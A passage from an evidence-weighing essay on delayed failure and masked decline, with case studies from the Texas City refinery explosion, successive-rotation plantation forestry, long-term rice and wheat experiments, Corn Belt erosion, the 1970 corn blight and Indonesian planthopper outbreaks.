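Several details fit the capability trap. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003–2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Benchmarks showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, as Du Pont had in 1991, and the refinery's managers set a goal of cutting that spending by 25%. The managers also tended to blame workers. A 2001 presentation attributed 90% of injuries to unsafe acts, and in 2004 a new programme collected 48,000 observations of how people worked, but these usually didn't cover process safety.

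### Testing Texas City against the four conditions

The refinery clearly meets the first condition, since bonuses and managers' contracts rewarded low costs and few injuries.

Texas City doesn't meet the second criterion as worded, because people did track the supporting conditions. The process-safety team counted leaks and overdue tasks, and senior executives heard repeated warnings. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. But the process-safety figures had no effect on anyone's pay, and executives took the falling injury rate as a sign of progress. People neglected these conditions despite measuring them, so better measurements alone would probably not have protected them.

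The third condition, that the pressure caused the erosion, is probably met. BP's own 2002 review tied the refinery's poor condition to the maintenance cuts. Neglected repairs also contributed directly to the explosion. Managers knew before the restart that three pieces of the tower's equipment, including its level transmitter, were faulty, and nobody fixed them.

BP rejected part of this account. A spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not named budget decisions as root causes, according to *CSB*, a trade-press article in EHS Today. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reports that BP disagreed with parts of the final report but did not elaborate.

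The cuts were not the only cause. The refinery was already in the lowest group for availability in 1992. Its vent system had been unsafe since the 1950s, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that budget pressure had contributed to several decisions not to replace it. The merger also broke up Amoco's central safety organisation. BP gave its other refineries the same 25% target in 1999, and at least one manager refused to carry it out in full. Comparing the later records of those refineries would test the effect of the cuts better than studying only the one that exploded.

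The explosion came about thirteen years after the first of these cuts and six years after BP's 25% target. In 2004, despite the fire and the deaths, the refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion, its highest ever. The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion. The delay separated the savings from their consequences, although some people still saw the danger, as the 2002 review shows. The refinery had nine managers between 1997 and the explosion. Two months before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that putting off spending on equipment had become more acceptable there because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

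## Forest plantations: what successive harvests show

The lag can be much longer in forestry than it was at Texas City, because a spruce may grow for eighty years or more before harvest. The best-known account of delayed failure in forests is in Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which begins with German scientific forestry.

In the late eighteenth century, German officials wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would produce. In one method, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and put a nail in every tree, using a different colour for each of five tree sizes. The number of nails missing from their boxes gave the count. Foresters also worked out how much wood a standard tree (*Normalbaum*) of each size contained, and drew up tables to predict the yield of whole forests. Real forests had too many species and ages to fit the tables well. Over time, foresters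 replaced many of them with straight rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce, which did fit the tables.

The first crop usually grew well, but the second was often much poorer. Scott relies here on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that the damage took about a century to show clearly. Plochmann put the loss at 20–30% of production over two or three generations of pure spruce.

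Scott's explanation is that the first spruce crop depended on soil that the earlier mixed forest had built up. Foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood, which had returned much of the nutrients to the ground. Timber volume is the metric here, and the soil is the support. If Scott is right, the soil could decline for a whole *rotation* (one full cycle of planting, growing and felling a stand of trees) without any sign of it in the harvest, and the forester who planted the trees would be dead before the next crop grew poorly.

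Testing this takes yields from successive crops on the same ground, and some way to rule out pollution, drought and a badly chosen species.

### Spruce in Saxony

The German forester Wiedemann's classic 1923 study covered the middle and lower elevations of Saxony's state forests, where large areas of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing slowly and looked ill. Julian Evans reports in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations* that 8% of the plantations had dropped two quality classes, which are foresters' grades for how well trees grow on a site. That is a serious loss in a small share of the forest. Plantations that dropped only one class would add to the loss, but 8% is still hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

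Researchers blamed the decline on insects, air pollution, single-species planting and intensive management. In an earlier review, *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans concludes that much of it came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Norway spruce grows best in cool, moist places, so the lower hills of Saxony suit it poorly. Young spruce in Saxony and neighbouring Thuringia now grows more vigorously than similar stands did 50 or 100 years ago. That would be unlikely if the soil were permanently exhausted, although extra nitrogen and carbon dioxide in the air have probably helped.

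Bad siting does not explain why the first crop grew well, since spruce on an unsuitable site should have struggled from the start. Perhaps the older soil could sustain one rotation of spruce but not more, in which case Scott and his critics are both partly right. Testing this would require records of the first crop and its soil on the sites that later failed.

### What foresters already knew

Foresters' histories tend to present scientific forestry as the necessary answer to over-exploitation, as Hölzl and Oosthoek point out in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*. That account flatters the profession, but Europe's forest area did shrink under human use and then grow again after modern forestry arrived, with the German states among the first to recover. Some spruce plantations must therefore have replaced worn-out woodland rather than the rich old forest with which Scott's story begins, and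 their first crop would have had less stored fertility to draw on.

Hölzl and Oosthoek also note that no central authority ran Germany's forests, except in the Nazi period and in Communist East Germany. Different states and owners tried different methods, so results from Saxony don't automatically apply to Bavaria.

Foresters also argued about single-species planting much earlier than Scott's account might suggest. By the 1880s some in Germany were warning that it spread disease and impoverished the soil. In 1922, after touring the continent, the Swedish forest scientist Henrik Hesselman criticised foresters who cared only for figures and yields and ended up with lifeless, unprofitable stands. He recommended mixing beech with conifers because beech leaves improved the soil. He still wanted Sweden to produce more timber, and even favoured clear-felling in the north, where he thought sunlight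 would speed up the release of nitrogen from the ground.

Some critics had warned about the soil, but few foresters had soil records long enough to show whether the critics were right about a particular forest.

### What "Waldsterben" meant

Scott adds that a new German word, *Waldsterben* ("forest death"), came into use for the worst cases of decline, but this was never the word's main meaning. Schäfer (2012), in *„Lamettasyndrom“ und „Säuresteppe“*, found it in print in 1922, in a report about Switzerland. A writer used it in 1930 for damage from mining and fumes in the Ruhr, and others used it after the Second World War for heavy felling by the occupying powers and for bark beetle outbreaks. In the 1960s some people wrote of "dying" forests when they complained about the spread of spruce, so Scott's usage has some basis.

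Most Germans learned the word *Waldsterben* in the early 1980s, as a name for the damage air pollution was supposedly doing to trees. BUND Naturschutz, a Bavarian campaign group, says in *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren* that two professors coined it on the group's 1981 press trip, but Schäfer's earlier examples rule this out. That autumn, Der Spiegel told readers in *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) that acid rain was killing the country's forests. By 1983, 99% of people in a national poll knew the word, according to lecture slides by Hein (2023). In a survey in late 1985, 53% agreed that every forest would be dead by 2000 if things went on as they were.

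The forests did not die. Many of the supposed symptoms had been misread, and by 1996 there were reports of German forests growing better than ever. Schäfer cautions that the forecasts had assumed the air would stay dirty. In 1983 the government strictly limited emissions from large power stations, so nobody can say how the trees would have fared otherwise.

Any damage from pollution has little bearing on Scott's argument that repeated planting wears out the soil, because sulphur dioxide falls on a first crop of spruce as well as a third.

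### Radiata pine in South Australia

South Australia provides much better evidence of a second-rotation decline. Foresters there started planting radiata pine in the early 1900s, largely on poor sandy soils. The first crop added 18–20 cubic metres of wood per hectare each year. Replanting began in the mid-1930s, and the second crop grew 25–40% more slowly, but the first reports of the decline appeared only in the early 1960s. By the end of that decade foresters knew that the problem affected the whole state, and long-term forecasts put the timber industry's future in doubt.

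The cause was mostly what happened between the two crops. After felling the first, crews burned the branches, tops and needles left on the ground, or pushed them into long heaps. This cleared the site for planting, but it also removed much of the organic matter from soil that had little to begin with. Grass then spread and competed with the young trees.

After early attempts at a cure failed, researchers in the early 1970s combined intensive weed control with a balanced fertiliser high in nitrogen. The trees responded so well that in 1976 foresters adopted the treatment for all second-rotation plantings, despite its cost. Those stands outgrew the first crop on the same sites. Managers also stopped burning the debris and began crushing it where it lay. Raison, Smethurst and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of Code of Practice for Plantation Forestry*, found that many third-rotation pine plantations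 in the region were substantially more productive than earlier rotations.

This case comes close to meeting all four conditions for delayed failure. Foresters did not routinely track organic matter, and about thirty years passed between the first replanting and the first published warnings. Growth recovered in experiments that conserved organic matter and controlled weeds, which is good evidence of cause. It is less clear that pressure to produce timber led anyone to burn the debris, but dealing with debris is a large part of the cost of replanting, so a cheap way to clear it would have saved money at once.

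A fire could destroy in hours organic matter that had taken decades to build up, whereas capability in the stock model declines gradually. The lag came from the pines, which need 25–35 years to reach harvest.

### Recovery or masking?

Higher yields in the third rotation don't prove that the soil has recovered, because the later crops had fertiliser, better weed control and better-bred trees, any of which could mask a lasting loss. Evans cites a survey of 24 published reports in which choosing the best parent trees raised timber volume by 35%. A gain of that size would just cancel a 25% fall in what the soil could produce.

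Plots that get no fertiliser come close to a withdrawal test. *Analysis of long term productivity and productive capacity* (2014), from FWPA, Australia's forest industry research body, summarises a study that measured radiata pine plots on infertile soil in 1961 and again in later rotations. The second crop grew 5–8% less than the first without much added fertiliser, but over 30% more with plenty of phosphate. The soil itself had lost some of its capacity, though far less than South Australia's early figures might suggest.

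Turner and Lambert (2013), in *Inter-Rotational Management and Productivity of Radiata Pine*, estimated how much the second crop at Lidsdale State Forest and other Australian sites should have gained from improvements in environment (3%), genetics (9%) and management (9%). Those gains would have brought growth to 14.6 cubic metres per hectare a year, but actual growth was only 12.2. The calculation implies that the first crop grew at roughly 12, so a manager comparing the two harvests would have seen no decline, even though the second fell about a sixth short of the expected figure. The shortfall could be due to lost soil fertility, or the assumed gains could have been too high.

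To check the soil directly, they fitted an equation to the first rotation at Lidsdale:

annual growth = 5.093 + 0.00305 × P + 0.0146 × Ca + 0.107 × K

P, Ca and K are the kilograms per hectare of phosphorus, exchangeable calcium and exchangeable potassium in the top 50 centimetres of soil, and growth is in cubic metres per hectare. The three nutrients accounted for about 76% of the variation in growth. Applying the equation to later soil samples then gave the growth expected from the change in nutrients alone. Calcium and potassium declined over successive rotations, which is the kind of gradual loss Scott had in mind. However, Turner and Lambert warn that finding changes in both soil and growth does not show that one caused the other.

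On some nutrient-rich sites, the second crop grew less wood than the first but yielded more saleable timber, apparently because fewer trees were deformed. Anyone tracking only sawmill output would have seen an improvement even though the forest was growing more slowly.

Fertiliser sometimes rebuilds the stock rather than masking its loss, so stopping it would not bring the old problem straight back. At Lidsdale, phosphate applied to the second crop still helped the third. British foresters needed phosphate to establish Sitka spruce in the uplands but have not had to apply it again when replanting. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, if two growth curves for radiata pine keep drawing apart as the trees age, either the site's resources or the trees' ability to use them has changed permanently. Applying this rule takes most of a rotation, and Turner and Lambert found that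 early differences between crops did not always last.

### Three rotations in Swaziland

The reports from South Australia worried foresters elsewhere, and in 1968 Evans began measuring pine growth in the Usutu Forest in Swaziland (now Eswatini). The forest covers about 62,000 hectares of *Pinus patula*. It was a demanding test because the company grew the trees without thinning or routine fertiliser and clear-felled them every 15 to 17 years. Evans measured the second and third crops on exactly the same ground, using plots across the whole forest that received no special treatment. For the first crop he had to rely on cut stems and paired plots, which are less accurate and probably overstate its growth slightly.

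These are the volumes at age 14 that Evans published in the 1990s, in cubic metres per hectare:

| Soil | Share of forest | Plots | First crop | Second crop | Third crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite and gneiss | 86% | 24 | 297 | 284 | 302 |
| Gabbro | 13% | 10 | 301 | 248 | 255 |

Yields held steady on the granite soils that cover most of the forest. On gabbro, a rock that weathers slowly and leaves the soil short of phosphate, the second crop was about 18% smaller than the first, but the third was no smaller than the second. A later update with more plots found the third crop 11% larger than the second on granite and 5% larger on gabbro, where the difference was too small to rule out chance.

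Evans acknowledges that better-bred seedlings may account for some of the third crop's growth on granite. But that crop also lived through a severe drought from 1989 to 1992, which should have slowed its growth. Perhaps more important, the company's crews left the logging debris scattered on the ground and replanted through it. Usutu therefore shows that intensive single-species forestry can maintain its yields when the organic matter stays on site. It is weaker evidence about plantations that burn or remove that material.

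Among the measured cases, the gabbro soils best support Scott's mechanism. The trees and managers were the same and the care was similar, yet the first crop seems to have used up something that the second lacked. Even on these soils, the decline did not continue past the second crop.

### Chinese fir and blue gum

The most worrying figures are for Chinese fir, which foresters have planted on about 6 million hectares in subtropical China. Chinese studies report that yields fell by around 10% from the first rotation to the second and by up to another 40% from the second to the third. In the worst case, the third crop would produce only 54% as much as the first. No one knows how much of the planted area has declined this badly.

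The practices there are nearly the opposite of those at Usutu. People take the whole tree, often including the foliage and bark and sometimes the roots. They burn what is left and cultivate the soil intensively, and grass and bamboo then invade. Ding and Chen, who measured the soil, pointed to nutrient loss and erosion after burning and concluded that the species itself was not to blame. They thought that ending the burning might even raise yields. This is plausible, but several harmful practices occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

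Harvests of Tasmanian blue gum, a eucalypt that growers in southern Australia cut for pulp every 10 to 15 years, suggest that later yields can also depend on soil water. Battaglia, White and colleagues (2015), in *The extent and causes of decline in productivity*, modelled a small set of plots where the second rotation had grown less than the first, particularly in Western Australia. Part of the decline came from differences in rainfall and soil water. Each millimetre of lost soil water reduced wood production by about 0.015 cubic metres per hectare, and in the worst case water accounted for an 8–10% drop. On sites that were already infertile, nutrients were also likely to limit later crops.

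If trees draw up deep soil water faster than rain replaces it, the store of water shrinks. A plantation can then do well for one rotation on water that built up before planting, and later harvests can fall once that water is used up. But a run of dry years, which growers don't cause, can also reduce the harvest.

### The German dieback since 2018

A severe three-year drought began in Germany in 2018, and the country's spruce forests started dying on a scale that surprised even people who had warned about them. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), which excerpts Gabriel Popkin's report in *Science*, describes a couple who bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany in 2002. One of their hillsides had been covered in tall, neatly spaced spruce that they planned to sell. Four years later it was bare except for brambles. The German Aerospace Center estimated from satellite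 images that the country lost about 501,000 hectares of tree cover between January 2018 and April 2021, nearly 5% of its forest.

Bark beetles did much of the killing. A healthy spruce can drown attacking beetles in resin, but a tree short of water produces less of it. Warm summers also give the beetles time to raise more broods. In a plantation, the next suitable tree is only a few metres away, and because the trees are all about the same age, a whole hillside becomes vulnerable at once. Uniform crops are similarly vulnerable to disease.

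It is hard to say how much of the loss came from uniform planting. Central European forest ecologists generally expect mixed forests of varied ages to withstand drought and beetles better, but many of the expected benefits still have little field evidence. Evans adds that artificial mixtures don't necessarily make a forest more stable, and that outbreaks tend to follow when a species doesn't suit its site. Pure stands of lowland spruce are both uniform and poorly suited to their sites, so their losses are weak evidence about the effect of uniformity alone. The drought also damaged many beech trees, which are native to much of Germany. The fairest comparison would be between pure and mixed stands of the same age, on similar soil, in the same dry summers.

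The dieback followed decades of good harvests, as a delayed failure would, but it doesn't obviously involve erosion. The diversity was lost when foresters planted the spruce, and a first-rotation stand was presumably as vulnerable to the drought as a third-rotation one. If repeated rotations had also weakened the soil, losses should be higher where spruce has been grown for longer, after allowing for the age of the trees and the site. Without that comparison, the dieback is better evidence that an outside shock hit a forest that had long been vulnerable than that the conditions supporting the forest had gradually worn away.

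### Which causes matter, and how often yields fall

Of the proposed causes, the loss of organic matter has the best evidence, and its effects can be large. Under one fast-growing tropical tree, *Paraserianthes falcataria*, erosion removed 0.8 tonnes of soil per hectare a year where the litter and undergrowth stayed in place and 79.8 tonnes where people had cleared them. The evidence for weeds is nearly as strong. Evans notes that competition from grasses or bamboo had become worse in all the main examples of declining yield. Both causes often occur together, since clearing a site bare also makes it easier for weeds to grow.

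The simplest version of Scott's mechanism, in which the trees use up the soil's nutrients, is weaker as a general explanation. One way to assess it is to divide the nutrients removed with the timber by those in the soil. For *Pinus patula* in Tanzania the ratio was below 0.1, which leaves plenty for later crops. For eucalypts at Jari in the Brazilian Amazon it was above 1, meaning that the harvest took more than the soil still held. Yet growth records from Jari suggest that yields have risen over successive rotations, which Evans attributes to better breeding and management. Either those improvements are masking a real decline or the ratio is too pessimistic. The second possibility has some support, because trees elsewhere have kept growing in soil where standard tests found almost no calcium.

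The available surveys suggest that yields fall in a minority of plantations. Second-rotation forest in the Netherlands generally grows about 30% faster than the first. Most second crops in Britain match or beat the first, and Norway spruce in Sweden also grows better the second time. Yields have fallen in maritime pine in the Landes region of France, in teak on some sites in India and Java, and on a few poor ridges near Nelson in New Zealand, where the decline proved temporary. Evans concludes that there is no widespread evidence of falling yields and that bad management explains most of the known cases.

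Nobody can turn this into a reliable percentage. Researchers have mostly compared rotations where foresters had already noticed a problem, which makes decline look more common than it is. Breeding, fertiliser and richer air can hide decline by raising yields on soil that may be getting worse. Many foresters have also lost the exact location of their old plots, and Evans's measurements at Usutu stop at the third crop. Three good harvests are strong evidence against a rapid collapse, but a loss of 2 or 3% per rotation could easily go undetected.

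## Crop monocultures: fertiliser, soil and shared weaknesses

Three crops of pine at Usutu took roughly fifty years to grow. Over a similar period, researchers in the Philippines harvested 147 crops of rice from a single hectare. A slow decline therefore has many more chances to show up in farm records than in forest records. But farmers also have more ways to mask it, since fertiliser and new varieties can keep yields up while the soil gets worse. Crops can also fail suddenly, without declining first. If most farmers in a region plant the same variety because it yields best, a disease that attacks it can spread through nearly every field.

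### Fifty years of continuous rice

The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) started its continuous cropping experiment at Los Baños in 1963, largely as a demonstration plot near its offices, according to Rice Today's *Lessons learned in the long term*. Since 1968 it has normally grown three crops a year there, in soil that is almost always flooded. Some plots get no nitrogen fertiliser and the rest get one of three rates. Staff regularly bring in the best new varieties, so the results don't depend on an outdated one.

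Yields fell anyway. From 1968 to 1991, the best variety in the most heavily fertilised plots lost 1.4–2.0% a year, depending on the season, as Dobermann, Dawe and colleagues found in *Reversal of Rice Yield Decline in a Long-Term Continuous Cropping Experiment* (2000). These are the average annual harvests in years with three crops, in tonnes per hectare:

| Period | No nitrogen | Highest nitrogen rate | Difference |
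|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–72 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| 1978–82 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| 1986–90 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| 1992 and 1995 | 11.0 | 19.2 | 8.2 |

By the late 1980s the fertilised plots had lost almost a third of their production. In 1991 the team began to manage them differently. It raised the top nitrogen rate in the dry season from 150 kilograms per hectare to about 200, and split the nitrogen into four doses instead of two, timed to the crop's needs. It also sprayed against a fungus and a stem-boring insect before they could do much damage.

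Production soon returned to 95% of its original level, but the early 1990s were also sunnier. Dry-season yields rose by 2.25 tonnes per hectare between 1989–91 and 1992–93. Dobermann and colleagues attributed 1.20 tonnes of this gain to extra sunlight, 0.37 to the higher nitrogen rate and 0.68 to other management changes, mainly the better timing. The share for sunlight may be too high, because 1989–91 was unusually dull.

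The rice had been running short of nitrogen. The team estimated that the soil was supplying each dry-season crop with about 25 kilograms less nitrogen per hectare than it had at the start. In 1991 the most heavily fertilised crop took up only 38% of the nitrogen applied, so making up the loss at that rate would have taken about 66 kilograms of extra nitrogen per hectare. With the new timing the crop took up about 55%, so about 45 kilograms would have been enough.

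Oddly, the soil had not lost organic matter, which stores most of its nitrogen, but the kind of organic matter had changed. *Scientific evidence of yield and productivity declines in irrigated rice systems*, by Cassman, Olk and Dobermann, reports that soil growing three flooded rice crops a year held more than twice as much carbon as soil under dryland rice. It also held two and a half times as much phenol per gram of carbon. Phenols build up when plant remains decay without oxygen, and they may lock nitrogen away.

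Interruptions to the planting gave this link some support, though nobody had proved it by 2000. In three years of the early 1990s, building work or a seed shortage limited the team to two crops a year. The soil dried out in between, and the next unfertilised crop averaged 5.3 tonnes per hectare, compared with 4.0 in years without a break. The benefit had disappeared by the following dry season. Dobermann and colleagues acknowledge that they had made up for the lost nitrogen without removing whatever was causing the loss.

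Nitrogen may not explain the whole decline. *Machine learning reveals drivers of yield sustainability* (Yamaguchi, Angeles and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed fifty years of data from the experiment. According to Asia Research News' *AI unlocks secrets of rice yield sustainability* (2025), the researchers concluded that warmer nights were also a critical factor in the early losses, which would mean that the soil caused only part of them.

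### How unfertilised plots reveal masking

In the 1990s, the plots without nitrogen were still producing only 71% of what they had at the start, although the field looked as if it had recovered when judged by its fertilised harvests alone. By then, nitrogen fertiliser was adding 8.2 tonnes a year, up from 4.7, so the harvest depended on it far more.

*Steady agronomic and genetic interventions are essential for sustaining productivity* (Ladha, Radanielson and colleagues, 2021) covers the experiment up to 2017. After adjustment for changes in variety, sowing date and fertiliser rate, unfertilised dry-season yields fell by about 48 kilograms per hectare a year throughout, while heavily fertilised yields stopped falling after the mid-1990s. In the late wet season, yields kept falling even on the fertilised plots, probably because of disease and insects.

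A growing gap between fertilised and unfertilised yields doesn't by itself prove masking, because the gap can also widen when fertilised yields rise. Researchers at Rothamsted in England have grown wheat on Broadbalk field since 1843, and one plot has had no manure or fertiliser since then. In 1991 that plot was yielding about 1.2 tonnes per hectare (Rothamsted Research, 1991), compared with about 1.5 tonnes in the 1840s on similar land nearby that was farmed in rotation. Well-fertilised plots averaged 6 to 7 tonnes, almost three times as much as the same treatments had given in the early years.

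The gap at Broadbalk grew because better varieties and crop care raised the fertilised yields. The unfertilised yield stayed low but stable for 150 years, which Evans takes as evidence that continuous wheat had not made the land "wheat sick". Rothamsted Research (2024) notes that organic matter has also stayed roughly constant in the soil that receives no added nutrients. At Los Baños, by contrast, the unfertilised yield fell. The sign of masking is an unfertilised yield that falls over time while the fertilised yield holds steady or rises.

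Even the unfertilised wheat has received some nitrogen, because air pollution adds it to the rain. Evans puts the amount at up to 30 kilograms per hectare a year, and this nitrogen could be hiding a slow decline in what the soil supplies.

Another weakness of permanent plots is that soil left without nitrogen for decades may have changed in ways that the fertilised soil next to it has not. Dobermann and colleagues call this a major limitation of such experiments. It is better to run a small withdrawal test by leaving out the fertiliser for one season on land that normally gets it.

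Cassman and colleagues describe a trial of this kind in the Philippines, in 24 to 36 farmers' fields. The researchers marked out three small plots in each field, where the farmers grew rice as usual but without nitrogen fertiliser. Yields on these plots ranged from 2 to 6 tonnes per hectare, although the soil types were similar. The farmers' usual fertiliser rates were unrelated to how much nitrogen their soil supplied, so some were paying for fertiliser they didn't need, while others applied too little to poor soil. Repeating the trial every few years would show a decline in the soil's nitrogen supply, which a single season can't.

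### Richer soil that feeds the crop less

At Los Baños, a manager who tracked the soil's condition by testing its organic matter would have reported 34 years of improvement and been badly misled. Nishigaki, Arai and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term soil carbon accumulation and nutrient depletion under intensive chemical fertilization*, analysed stored soil samples from 1985 to 2019. Total carbon and total nitrogen rose steadily, even though staff removed all the straw after each harvest, but the share of the nitrogen that plants could use fell by half.

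In the same samples, potassium in the high-yielding plots fell below the level at which rice becomes deficient, even though the irrigation water supplied a large amount. Phosphorus built up wherever farmers or researchers applied more than the crop removed. Concepcion's *Is intensive rice farming exhausting our soils*, IRRI's own account of the research, quotes the team as saying that fertiliser is "effectively masking the underlying decline in indigenous soil fertility".

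Using fertiliser to mask the loss of one nutrient can speed up the loss of another. At a second long-term site in the Philippines, researchers raised the nitrogen rate in the early 1990s from 140 to 200 kilograms per hectare. Cassman and colleagues' figures show that, in plots that also got phosphorus, leaving out potassium reduced rice yields by 0.6 tonnes per hectare at the old nitrogen rate and by 2.6 tonnes at the new one. The difference grew partly because the plots with potassium now got twice as much of it. The original potassium dose had once been enough for yields above 8 tonnes per hectare, but only while the soil still had its own reserves.

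### Topsoil in the US Corn Belt

Few records describe the soil of the American Midwest before farmers ploughed it, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how much has been lost. Topsoil is rich in organic carbon, which makes it darker than the subsoil beneath. Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2021), in *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt*, used satellite images of bare, ploughed fields to find where the subsoil had reached the surface, which was mostly on rounded hilltops. They measured how closely topsoil loss followed the shape of the ground, then used detailed elevation maps to predict the loss across 390,000 square kilometres.

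An estimated 35% of the cultivated area (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had lost all its topsoil. This lowered yields by about 6%, at a cost of $2.8 billion a year. The loss of soil from hilltops suggests that ploughing is an important cause, because each pass drags a little soil downhill. Water alone would be more likely to strip the slopes and channels.

Other soil scientists disagree about whether the 35% estimate is too high. In 2019, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that none of the same fields had lost all their topsoil, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nation's Corn Belt Has Lost a Third of Its Topsoil*. But the department's models leave out erosion by ploughing, and a surveyor who takes a sample at the bottom of a hill will miss the bare patch at the top. Rick Cruse of Iowa State University had no objection to the new estimate, while Andrea Basche of the University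 of Nebraska thought it might be a little high. Michelle Wander of the University of Illinois told MPR News, in *New evidence shows fertile soil gone from Midwestern farms* (2021), that the assumptions used to fill gaps in the data probably exaggerate the loss. She added that some topsoil may have mixed with the layers below instead of disappearing.

The directly measured fields covered only 210 square kilometres, about 0.05% of the region, so the regional estimate depends on whether hills elsewhere have eroded in the same way. The yield estimate is even less certain, because Thaler, Larsen and Yu (2020), in *Remote Sensing Derived Topsoil and Agricultural Economic Losses, Midwestern USA*, took the effect of erosion on yield from a 1982 publication. Spread over the eroded third of the land, a 6% overall loss means those fields yield about 17% less than they would without erosion. Modern fertiliser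 and varieties may have changed that figure in either direction.

None of this has made the region's yields fall. American maize yields have increased more than fivefold since the 1930s and still grow by a little over 1% a year, so a 6% loss equals about five years of growth. This resembles the case in the stock model where steady improvement elsewhere hides the whole decline. The Corn Belt is therefore an example of masking, but not yet of delayed failure. The satellite images also can't show when the soil was lost. Much of it may have been lost before the 1940s, under methods farmers have since given up.

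Erosion continues, however. UMass Amherst's *Saving Our Soil* describes later research by the same group, which puts current losses at about 1.1 kilograms per square metre a year. The Department of Agriculture treats losses of up to 1 millimetre a year as tolerable, but the group found that limit to be about 25 times the sustainable rate. Ending ploughing altogether would prevent about 95% of the erosion expected over the next century.

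Some companies make biofuel from maize stover, the stalks and leaves left after harvest. This new market could add to the pressure on the soil, because stover left on the field protects the ground. *Soil erosion and lateral carbon fluxes from corn stover-derived biofuel* (2025) estimates that the extra erosion costs up to $63 per hectare a year where farmers grow maize every year, remove two-thirds of the stover and take no steps to conserve the soil. For land in rotation, the highest estimate is $36. A typical farm's net return is about $316 per hectare, but much of the damage happens downstream, in rivers and coastal waters, so it doesn't appear in the farmer's accounts.

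### The 1970 corn blight

Maize growers lost a different kind of protection in the 1950s and 1960s because of the price of seed. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two parent lines side by side and has to stop the female line from pollinating itself. Crews used to pull off its tassels by hand. Breeders then found that maize with "Texas cytoplasm" produces no working pollen, so it doesn't need this labour.

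A plant inherits its cytoplasm, the part of each cell outside the nucleus, from its mother. Every seed from a mother with Texas cytoplasm therefore carries it too, although a gene from the father can restore pollen production in the plants the farmer grows. By 1970 around 85% of American maize had Texas cytoplasm. Farmers could still choose between many hybrids, so the crop looked more diverse than it was.

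There were several warnings. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had rarely done serious damage in the United States. But *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that researchers in the Philippines discovered a new strain in 1961 and that it reached the Corn Belt in 1969. Farm Progress (2020) reports that people had already seen the disease in southern states in 1968.

The clearest warning came from another disease, yellow leaf blight. Plant scientists in Wisconsin noticed that it had badly damaged the female rows in seed fields but hardly touched the male rows. They then planted pairs of lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025).

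In February 1970 the new strain of southern corn leaf blight appeared in southern Florida. According to *Corn panic*, it had covered the whole state and most of Mississippi by mid-June. Warm, wet weather helped the wind-borne spores move north. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the national loss at about 16% of the crop, worth some $8 billion in today's money. Bruns gives 15%. Shike's *When the Corn Died* gives 25%, but that is hard to reconcile with the county records. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) found yields far below normal in the southeast and parts of the southern Corn Belt, but normal or good further north and west.

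Most fields in the north and west also carried Texas cytoplasm, so uniformity alone can't explain where the losses occurred. Weather and when the fungus arrived must have mattered too. But a disaster on this scale could not have happened without Texas cytoplasm. Researchers later found that a single gene in it both stops pollen production and makes the plant sensitive to a toxin from the fungus. Seed companies selected for plants that made no pollen because this saved them money, and in doing so they spread the sensitivity to the toxin.

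The epidemic lasted only one season. Seed companies returned to pulling tassels by hand and planted more maize with normal cytoplasm. A reader's comment on Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) suggests that resistant seed may have covered as much as half of the acreage in 1971, and that better weather also helped. The comment is thin evidence for the exact share, but the quick recovery is not in doubt. Breeders still had normal cytoplasm in their collections and multiplied it in about a season.

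### Why uniform crops fail all at once

Growing only one variety can make large losses more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose, for illustration, that each variety has a 5% chance every year of meeting a disease that halves its yield. The average loss is 2.5% a year whether a region grows one variety or ten. With one variety, the region loses half its harvest about once every twenty years. With ten grown in equal amounts and failing independently, the chance of losing at least a quarter of the harvest in a given year is about 1 in 16,000.

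A farmer who plants only the best variety gets a slightly higher average yield, and in most years the choice looks right. If the crop has a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance of ten years without a failure is about 60%, so ten good harvests are only weak evidence that the crop is safe.

The calculation depends on the varieties failing independently. In 1970 they did not, because hybrids with different names shared one cytoplasm. Counting the varieties on sale would have missed the danger. It would have been more useful to identify what most of the crop had in common and then test whether that made the crop vulnerable to any known disease, as the Wisconsin scientists had done.

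As in the German spruce forests, the crop did not have to deteriorate before it failed. A maize field with Texas cytoplasm was no weaker in 1970 than in 1960. The timing of the failure depended on when the new strain arrived, so measuring gradual decline in the fields could not have predicted it.

### Brown planthoppers in Indonesia

Indonesian rice fields lacked the animals that protect rice by eating pests. One such pest, the brown planthopper, is a few millimetres long and sucks sap from rice stems. In large numbers, these insects can kill a whole field. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the government encouraged farmers to spray insecticide regularly to increase rice production, at times paying around 80% of the cost.

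Spraying kills planthoppers, but it also kills the spiders and bugs that prey on them. The planthopper lays its eggs inside the plant, where many insecticides don't reach. The young then hatch into a field with few predators and multiply faster than the spiders can return. A farmer who sees more planthoppers usually sprays again, which keeps the predators away and makes the problem worse, as in the capability trap.

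Breeders released varieties that resisted the planthopper, but the insect adapted to some of them within a few years. Indonesia suffered severe outbreaks in the mid-1970s and again in 1985–86, soon after becoming self-sufficient in rice. In November 1986 President Suharto banned 57 insecticides from use on rice. The government also ended the subsidy by 1989 and started training farmers to check for pests and predators before spraying.

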